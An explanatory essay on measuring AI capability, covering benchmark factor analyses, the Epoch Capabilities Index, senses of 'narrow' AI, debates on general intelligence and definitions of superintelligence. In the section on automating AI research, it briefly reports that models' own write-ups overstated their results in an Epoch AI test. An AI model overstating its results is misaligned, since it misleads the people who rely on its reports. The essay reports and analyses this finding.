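The number of factors that researchers find depends partly on how they analyse the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. In the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. After Kearns converted the same scores to a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. Zhu mentions two earlier studies of other collections of scores, one of which found three factors and the other eight.

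*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models. The best description combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. A general factor alone predicted held-out answers less accurately, and benchmark factors alone couldn't explain why scores on different benchmarks were correlated. The evidence therefore supports a strong general factor, but not the view that models differ in only one way.

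### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score based on 39 benchmarks. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare models that had taken different tests. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%, so few old and new models have taken the same ones. The method assumes that:

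score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a steepness of 2, the formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 27% and GPT-5 would score 75%. Epoch AI has since changed the units of capability so that GPT-5's is 150.

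The single number fits the data well. On benchmarks with scores for more than 40 models, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. It also closely tracks time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. The largest errors resembled the pattern in Burnham's second component, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that included images.

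Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that one number captures a model's capabilities, though they say this is "of course not the case". They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much in the index. The index still has the problem of choosing weights, but the choice has less effect on which model ranks higher where scores correlate strongly.

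Forecasters can also extrapolate the index. The best models' scores had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that continued, the best model in October 2028 would score about 4.4. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive because it ignores what is causing the trend.

### Why high correlations can mislead

Two unrelated skills will correlate if both improve over time. Suppose developers release four models a year, and each model takes a translation test and an algebra test. The table lists each model's translation score, then its algebra score.

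| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 35, 25 | 35, 35 |
| 2024 | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| 2025 | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 75, 65 | 75, 75 |

Within any one year, a model's translation score does not predict its algebra score. Across all three years, the two scores have a correlation of 0.91, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variation, but only because newer models are better at both tasks.

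Real scores show some of this effect. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu did something similar, the largest of three factors fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the common variation, but that estimate is so uncertain that the data are compatible with no fall at all. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the correlation remained in each case, so release dates and model size explain part of the general factor but probably not all of it.

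These adjustments can also remove too much. Zhu points out that newer models have better data and training methods, so part of what the adjustments remove is real progress. A company choosing between two models released in the same month should use the adjusted correlations, because both models benefited from the same progress. Someone predicting whether the models of 2029 will beat today's at most tests can rely on the unadjusted ones, as long as whatever has been raising all the scores together keeps doing so.

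AI models also differ from human test-takers in ways that adjusting for dates doesn't correct. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If those collections contain plenty of both chemistry and law, models that absorb more of the text will do better at both subjects, even if knowing chemistry doesn't help with law. Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and try to raise their scores on all of them.

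Hardy and colleagues warn that leaderboards also contain large numbers of modified versions of a few original models. Scores from these versions aren't independent evidence of how abilities go together across AI models in general. The researchers also found that who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

### What the scores predict about untested tasks

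Burnham describes two explanations for the general factor, which he calls "deep" and "contingent". Under the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises that ability improves the model at everything. Under the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that are good at many things. Scores on popular benchmarks would rise together under either explanation.

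The two worlds would differ on tasks that developers haven't worked on. In a deep world, a model's general score should predict its performance on a new and unusual test. In a contingent world, even the best models could do badly on that test until someone collected suitable training data. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can add in this way, but "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". Broad progress would then depend on continued investment.

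If the deep explanation is right, forecasters can treat rising benchmark scores as evidence that AI is also improving at jobs no benchmark covers, but if the contingent one is right, AI could keep improving at the tests while making little progress at a job for which no one has gathered data.

Burnham thinks the Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training data, although such training might still improve models at other tasks. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no model had seen in training. Outsiders don't know what models have seen, though, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks would be unusual for them. People may also pay more attention to benchmarks that the best models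 fail.

Zhu ran a milder version of this test by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of most interest, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools, the average score on the other tests accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for release timing and model size. Using three factors instead of one average raised the figure to 81% with the statistical methods that fitted the data best. With another family of methods, three factors predicted the scores less accurately than the average did.

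The result shows that a general score can predict performance on a benchmark excluded from the analysis. But developers knew about all twelve benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the score can predict performance on tasks they didn't account for. Also, whenever Zhu hid one of the four work benchmarks, he could still use the other three to predict it.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use to study the brain. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks, which fits the deep explanation. But scores on one part of the tests, the picture puzzles known as Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark averages. Both results are uncertain because they come from at most ten models.

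GPT-5.6 did badly on the third version of the ARC-AGI puzzles after nearly mastering the first two, as we would expect on an unfamiliar test if the contingent explanation were right. Astra did much better two months later, partly because of a change of software. The rest of the improvement could have come from training on similar puzzles or from a more general ability, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

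### Why the gaps between scores are hard to interpret

Even if a single score ranks AI models correctly, the gaps between their scores may mean very little. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that this is true of every current measure of AI capability. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but a rise of one point on a test isn't always the same amount of improvement. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better.

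In the Epoch index, the distances between models depend on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose. When the steepness is 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. There is no independent evidence that these improvements are equal. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well as the curve and would space the models differently. According to the essay, however, this choice alone has only a small effect on the overall picture.

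A bigger problem is that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark designers try to write questions that separate the best current systems, and they wrote many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 onwards, just as reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones, according to the essay, so some of the acceleration may come from the new tests. The essay calls this evidence "far from conclusive", because the data would look the same if AI progress really had sped up.

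Distances between models on the index sometimes conflict with people's impressions. Ho and colleagues' method implied that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggested that more releases in between made the later jump less noticeable, or that the estimates for older models were unreliable. The essay instead argues that the size of a jump on this scale was never meaningful.

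A forecast that the best model will score above 200 on the index by a given date can still be resolved, as long as Epoch AI keeps publishing the index and doesn't change its units again. The argument is a bigger problem for forecasts that depend on the shape of the curve, such as a claim that progress is slowing down or about to accelerate sharply. The index has risen in roughly straight lines while time horizons have risen exponentially, and the essay treats these as the same progress plotted on different axes. It recommends asking instead about specific consequences, such as cybersecurity incidents or unemployment, which people already know how to interpret.

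### Where people belong among the models

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale is weaker against the claim that Astra is more capable than GPT-4, because scores on different tests are strongly correlated across AI models. It is still a strong objection to the claim that a model has reached human level, since people's strengths differ from those of the models.

This is clearest on tests that both people and AI models have taken. Most people score almost perfectly on the early ARC-AGI puzzles, which were hard for language models for years. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, capable people without specialist training score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model by August 2026 scored about 95%. No single number can rank people above a model on the puzzles and below it on the science questions. According to the y-axis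 essay, an index like Epoch's would work less well if people took the AI benchmarks, or if AI models took IQ tests.

People and models can also find different parts of the same task difficult. In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. All the models had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. People had trouble remembering their moves, but these models struggled to use information they had already been given. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found roughly the same versions of the tests hard as people did. The other eight either showed no such similarity or tended to do relatively better where people struggled.

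In August 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index to include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. When they used a single score, they had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Using four scores instead allowed them to include those benchmarks and predict held-back results much better.

| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models in August 2026 | Forecast |
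|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above average adults, but below experts | Level with an expert by spring 2027, and past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Difficult science questions | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
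| Older question answering | Early language benchmarks | Unknown, because recent models hadn't taken the tests | None |

The four abilities depend partly on the researchers' assumptions, so they aren't a discovery about the structure of intelligence. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model tend to be better than old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the forecast dates by a few months to several years. The lead in science may also come more from remembering facts across a whole field than from doing research.

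The forecasts were made just before the release of Astra, so the dates they predict may already be too late. They are mainly useful for showing that, once people are included in the data, the date when AI reaches human level depends on the task and on which people it is compared with. On science questions, AI had already reached human level. On long computer tasks, it was expected to match a skilled generalist around the time of the forecasts and a committee of experts the following year. On abstract puzzles, the estimates ranged from "probably already" for matching an average adult to 2028 for matching the best performers.

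## In what sense current AI systems are still narrow

People who think AI still falls short of human intelligence often call it narrow. The word first described programs like Deep Blue, which could do one task or a small fixed set of tasks, but people now use it for at least four different shortcomings:

- doing only one task
- failing at anything unlike the training data
- not learning from experience after release
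- being unable to act in the physical world

These senses of "narrow" don't always go together. A driverless taxi acts in the physical world but does only one job, while a chatbot can discuss almost any subject but can't pick up a cup. "AI will still be narrow in 2030" could therefore be any of four predictions, and the evidence available in late 2026 makes some of them much more plausible than others.

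### Doing only one task

Leading AI models are no longer narrow in this sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) compares them with older programs such as MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and SYSTRAN, which translated text. Engineers choose a narrow system's tasks in advance and usually collect labelled examples of each. Language models instead handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and often images or sound as well as text.

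They can also follow instructions for a task nobody planned. One of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's examples is the invented word "equiantonyms", meaning opposites with the same number of letters. A model that has never seen the word can read the definition and suggest "give" and "take".

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because the AI has to deliver finished work. It consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The table adds later scores from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

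| Reported in | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | About 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

A human wouldn't necessarily score 100%. If judges compared the work of two equally good freelancers and never declared a tie, each would win about half the time. Fable 5.2 may therefore be closer to professional level on these projects than its 41.3% score makes it seem.

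The projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, though. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but note that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high score wouldn't imply that AI could do a whole digital job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Its verdict on whether they could automate the organization was "not yet".

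If "AGI" means only the opposite of narrow AI in this original sense, it is reasonable to say that AGI has arrived. But knowing that a system isn't limited to one task doesn't help much in predicting how well it does each task. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.2 can both do a very wide range of tasks, but Fable 5.2 completed more than six times as many of the freelance projects as GPT-5.5.

### Failing outside their training

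A system that can do a wide range of tasks could still fail whenever it met something new. Its developers might have widened the range one task at a time by collecting data for each, as in the "contingent" explanation of test scores. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Yann LeCun suggests that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not stored knowledge or skills.

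Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of this because their solutions can't have been in the training data. In 2026, AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Anthropic says its newest model also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

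These results count against a common objection. In early 2026, a commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argued that language models can interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. The commenter saw no reason to expect original proofs. Another commenter replied that the distinction is hard to apply, because text varies in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the earlier examples. Language models produced original proofs within the year, so either they can extrapolate or interpolation can achieve much more than the objection assumed.

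Models have done much worse at inventing ways to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers chose models that had never seen the paper on this method and checked whether they could find an equally good method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' own write-ups also overstated their results.

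*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found something similar with a different method. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded their work and found no substantial progress on the questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the failure to a lack of creativity and judgement, and leaves open how quickly more targeted training could overcome it.

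Both studies are small, with one human method in the first and two papers in the second. Epoch AI also compared the models with an invention that had already succeeded. Most human researchers given a few days on the same problem would probably fall short of it too, so the 15% figure does not measure the models against a typical researcher.

Feedback may be one reason for the contrast with mathematics. A computer can check each step of a formal proof quickly and with certainty, whereas an experiment in training a model is slow and expensive, and its result may be partly luck. The researcher also has to judge which idea to test next. If this is right, the unfamiliarity of a task matters less than how easily an AI system can check its progress. But developers also train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so the reason could be practice instead.

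Evidence from games is mixed as well. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which language models rewrote the software around an agent that played the ARC-AGI-3 games. The changes helped on the games the models had practised with. On unfamiliar games, the average gain was 2.80 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35, so there may have been no benefit.

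AI systems can also overcome a weakness quickly. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Simon Chen, 2026) reports that a few months earlier, the best models could barely beat this strategy game. The best models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Failure at an unfamiliar task shows that a system is narrow today, but it is weak evidence about how next year's systems will perform.

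### Not learning on the job

A new employee should learn from a mistake within days, but most language models keep the same parameters after release, so they can carry a lesson forward only in notes or in the text of a long conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such notes as a workaround for poor long-term memory.

By late 2026, some models could learn a good deal from practice. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, describes an Epoch AI benchmark in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. However, ten playthroughs of one game provide much less experience than a year in a job.

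A job also requires people to keep old skills while learning new ones. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests this with 802 tasks in 17 sequences. At each stage, the agent gets more tools, more written instructions for particular skills, or more specialist agents to call on. Although the underlying model stays the same, agents can start failing at tasks they had already solved. In the worst case, the measure of change on earlier tasks was −34.7%. People also sometimes get worse temporarily after an office installs new software, but they usually recover with practice.

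Chen and colleagues, who believe that AI already has general intelligence, don't think slow learning counts against that view. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is a fair reply to the objection that language models need an enormous amount of text in training, but it doesn't answer an employer's complaint that an AI system keeps making the same mistake.

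### Not acting in the physical world

AI is still clearly weaker than people at physical work. LeCun complains that robots can't do what any cat can, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but walking through a cluttered room and handling unfamiliar objects proved far harder, a contrast researchers call Moravec's paradox. A common explanation is that evolution refined movement and perception over a very long time, so people find them easy and underestimate how difficult they are.

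Driverless taxis show that AI can act in the physical world, but the software that drives them does little else. No machine yet combines a chatbot's range with useful manual skill. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But designing a device is mostly desk work, and a good result in a robotics evaluation doesn't show that a system could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

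This limitation matters more to forecasts that define AGI by paid work than to those that define it by cognitive tasks. For example, predicting how AI will affect plumbers requires a forecast about robots, regardless of how language models progress.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

Chen and colleagues accept several of these shortcomings but argue that AI is generally intelligent anyway. They use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. People infer that a coworker is intelligent from conversation and from the problems the coworker can solve, without looking inside the coworker's head, and Chen and colleagues think people should judge machines the same way.

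No single test settles the matter, so Chen and colleagues look at three tiers of evidence. In the University of California's account of their article, Erika Johnson describes the lowest tier as basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argued in February 2026 that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that this was already more than people demand of one another. The mathematical results since then arguably belong in the superhuman tier, at least within mathematics.

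They also reject several requirements that would exclude most people. A generally intelligent system doesn't have to be free of errors, master every subject, work like a human brain or be superintelligent. Few people could pass as experts in law, physics and translation, but we still consider the rest generally intelligent.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had reached much the same conclusion in 2023. They compared that year's language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. On this view, later models are better examples of something that already exists. The two were more cautious about exams, and thought that models that passed law exams still weren't qualified lawyers. A person who passes such an exam can usually do many related things, but developers may have tuned a model to that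 type of question.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in a comment at Daily Nous that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. His example is a look-up table large enough to contain a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any written test, but nobody would think it was intelligent, so people should also consider how a system produces its output. Maudlin compares this to a shopper who can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if they know that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

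Such a table could never exist, because 30 symbols allow about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible messages of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this and says the example makes a conceptual point. He adds that an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller, as language models show, but this assumes the disputed claim that language models are unintelligent. The recent proofs also make the comparison less apt, because somebody has to fill in a look-up table, and nobody could have entered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had found one.

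Maudlin's objection makes no difference to some forecasts, since a mindless system that could do every office job would put just as many people out of work as one with a mind. It matters more for predicting what a system will do on tasks that nobody has tried. A system that had memorized its answers would fail on tasks it had no answers for, while one that had worked them out might not.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the inference for another reason. It argues that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems of a kind that mathematics can't adequately describe. It also argues that audits of benchmark methods seriously weaken rising scores as evidence of general ability. These doubts are a reason to distrust many published scores, but they apply less to a computer-checked proof of an open problem.

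Another philosopher, Daniel Story, points out at Daily Nous that the definition changes partway through the argument. Chen and colleagues start with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They answer critics who say this includes controlling a body by replying that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent, and that demanding a body shows a bias towards humans. Story responds that the definition was already based on humans. The alien might well be intelligent without being an AGI in the original sense, because it couldn't do the human tasks that involve movement. A forecaster has to pick one of these standards, because leading models are much closer to meeting the one that doesn't require a body.

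Will Conner raises a similar problem about independence in the same discussion. He thinks general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals when its situation changes. Chen and colleagues conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked a question. Conner thinks they reach this conclusion too quickly. The distinction matters for forecasting AI's effects, because a system that only answers questions can't run a company unless somebody keeps asking it what to do next.

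The other criticisms concern whether "general intelligence" refers to one thing. Magnus calls human-level intelligence a grab bag of abilities. In *Turing cycles*, he complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of C-3PO from *Star Wars*. He also thinks the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people treat a mixture of abilities as one thing.

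Kenny Easwaran, also writing at Daily Nous, questions Chen and colleagues' decision to set aside the view that nobody, not even a human, has general intelligence. They suggest that Alan Turing would have set it aside too, but Easwaran isn't convinced. In Turing's precise sense, a universal computing machine can imitate any other machine if it has a description of it, but the imitation is generally much slower than the original. If intelligence includes responding in good time, a machine could be universal in this sense and still not be very intelligent.

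### Whether humans are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, defends the view that Chen and colleagues set aside. It argues that people only seem general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. An educated adult can do many things, but most of them mattered to human survival.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that calling human abilities "general" just means taking whatever humans can do as the standard. They use chess to answer the possible objection that people can specialize in anything, even if no individual does everything. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is very good compared with other people but poor compared with computers, and it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that humans as a species are bad at chess.

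They also use the No Free Lunch theorem from computer science, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Its basic idea is that no method of learning or searching beats the others when we average over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees two symbols, each either 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. Three symbols can form eight sequences. A program that always predicts a repeat of the second symbol is right in four of them, and so is a program that follows any other rule. One rule can do better than another only if some sequences are more common than others.

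In the real world, some problems are more likely than others. A child who has seen the sun rise every morning is right to expect it tomorrow, because the world has regular patterns that a good learner can use. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a system that is better than all others across every possible problem, counted equally, but it is compatible with a system that is better than people at every problem people care about.

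Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover everything a computer could do. They add that a system dividing limited energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. These are good reasons not to expect AI that excels at everything, but few forecasters expect that. Even Legg and Hutter's universal measure gives simpler problems more weight.

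Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialized AI will generally beat general-purpose AI. They think, for example, that people shouldn't use the same AI to predict how proteins fold and to do the laundry. They cite AlphaFold, a specialized system that dramatically improved protein structure prediction, and point out that training a system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. The evidence from 2026 is less favourable to their view, because general-purpose models have done very well in mathematics and programming. Goldfeder and colleagues can reply that many of these models send each query to specialized groups of parameters, and so are specialized internally. But if a single model that does almost everything counts as specialized, their claim becomes very hard to disprove.

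Demis Hassabis has rejected LeCun's claim that humans aren't general. In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it is learning. But he argued that brains, and the AI models behind today's chatbots, are approximately Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis also found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

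Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confused the two ideas, and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They are right that, even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, 20 yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, and a rule could assign "yes" or "no" to each combination. Almost all such rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorize its output for each of the million or so combinations.

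But hardly anyone would want to learn such a rule, so being unable to learn it is a poor reason to call people narrow. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines, by contrast, sets the standard too low. Given enough time and memory, an ordinary laptop could also compute anything computable, yet a laptop that runs only a chess program is a standard example of narrow AI. His point about inventing chess is stronger. People keep creating new tasks for themselves, and tools to help with them, far more than any other animal does. In that comparative sense, humans are very general, even though they can't learn everything.

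Hassabis and LeCun disagreed about whether "general" is the right word for humans, but they largely agreed that AI hadn't caught up with people. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that LeCun also thought language models alone wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence. If LeCun is right, AGI is a misleading name, but that doesn't affect forecasts of when AI will match people at a stated list of tasks.

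### What one failure or success shows

Much of the public argument about whether AI is narrow relies on single examples. At Leiter Reports, one commenter described a test by the economist Gary Smith, who asked language models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the possum well but placed the labels more or less at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter took this as a sign that the models know only text and have no experience of the world. Another commenter suspected an engineering problem, because developers had often trained the image components separately and added them later.

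Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why mistakes like this prove less than they seem to. They discuss image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier give a picture an absurd label by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This finding weakens some critics' conclusion that classifiers don't understand what they are labelling.

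If intelligence has many dimensions, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle shows only that an AI system has a blind spot. The mistake might show that the system was nowhere near human level if intelligence had a single scale, because no person would make it. People also have blind spots, such as seeing two equal lines as different lengths in a well-known optical illusion, and nobody treats this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

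The same reasoning applies to successes, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't treat a high IQ test score as evidence that an AI system has wider abilities. The models of 2026 fit their argument well. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that Epoch AI reported a 2% result for one version of Claude in inventing a training method.

Single examples also mislead because people choose extreme ones. Among 10,000 ordinary tasks, a critic can find 100 failures by a system that succeeds at 99% of them, and an advertiser can find 100 successes by a system that fails at 99%. A better method is to choose a varied set of tasks in advance and count the successes, as the Remote Labor Index does. One absurd failure there would lower Fable 5.2's result only from 99 projects to 98.

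An absurd error can still matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in 1% of the steps of a 100-step job. If the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the system will complete the job without a serious mistake only about 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise that to about 90%. A broadly capable system could therefore still be too unreliable to work unsupervised, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do the job alone should find out how often such errors happen and whether the system detects them.

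## Whether superintelligence is a clearer concept than AGI

A forecaster could try to avoid arguments about uneven abilities by predicting a superintelligence, a system so capable that its remaining weaknesses hardly matter. This concept has an advantage over AGI. If a machine is better than people at every task, it is ahead however anyone weights the tasks, so nobody needs an overall score. But Bostrom's definition requires AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, which leaves forecasters to decide what "greatly", "virtually all" and "domains of interest" mean.

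### Bostrom's definition, phrase by phrase

"Greatly exceeds" can have a clear meaning in chess, where the Elo rating system predicts results from past games. A player 400 points ahead should score about 91% against the opponent, and one 800 points ahead about 99%. Anyone who defines a great lead as 800 points can check whether a machine has one. Scientific creativity and wisdom have no such ratings, so observers would have to judge the size of the lead. Some tasks leave no room for a lead, such as noughts and crosses, which a child can learn to play perfectly.

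It also matters which humans the machine has to beat. Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In a later reply to critics, he notes that average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. He thinks even this would produce only greater-than-human intelligence, not superintelligence.

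Tiwari's *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (2026) reports a different standard, attributed to OpenAI, under which superintelligence can outperform the smartest humans even when they use AI. If those people can use the same system, they can always submit its answer, so it can beat them only if they slow it down or spoil its work. In that case, a forecast based on this standard is about when people will stop adding anything to what the system does. If they can use only weaker AI, the standard becomes harder to meet whenever the weaker AI improves.

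Definitions of superintelligence also differ on whether speed counts. Bostrom counts a system that thinks like a person, only much faster, as one form of superintelligence. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone doesn't make a system more intelligent. So two forecasters could agree on how a copy of a good engineer running a thousand times faster would affect engineering, but disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

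"Virtually all" allows exceptions without limiting how important they can be. In the diagram mentioned earlier, a superintelligence exceeds people in 17 of 20 domains, or 85%. Dividing each of the other three into four narrower domains would put it ahead in 17 of 29, or 59%. Counting domains therefore can't settle whether the exceptions are acceptable. A machine that is worse than people only at judging perfume is very different from one that is worse only at long-term planning, because the second would still depend on people for its plans.

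The number of exceptions allowed can also move the date by many years. Suppose AI greatly exceeds people in 17 of 20 domains by 2030, and in the last three by 2033, 2038 and 2045. A forecaster who accepts three exceptions will say 2030, one who accepts a single exception will say 2038, and one who accepts none will say 2045.

What counts as a "domain of interest" depends on whose interest counts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that any measure of intelligence people devise will be centred on humans and so distort what it measures. Chalmers answers that such a measure will at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in that would still matter enormously. This is a good answer for forecasters, who usually want to know how AI will affect people. But a bank, an army and a hospital care about different abilities, so forecasters still have to specify in advance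 which abilities they mean.

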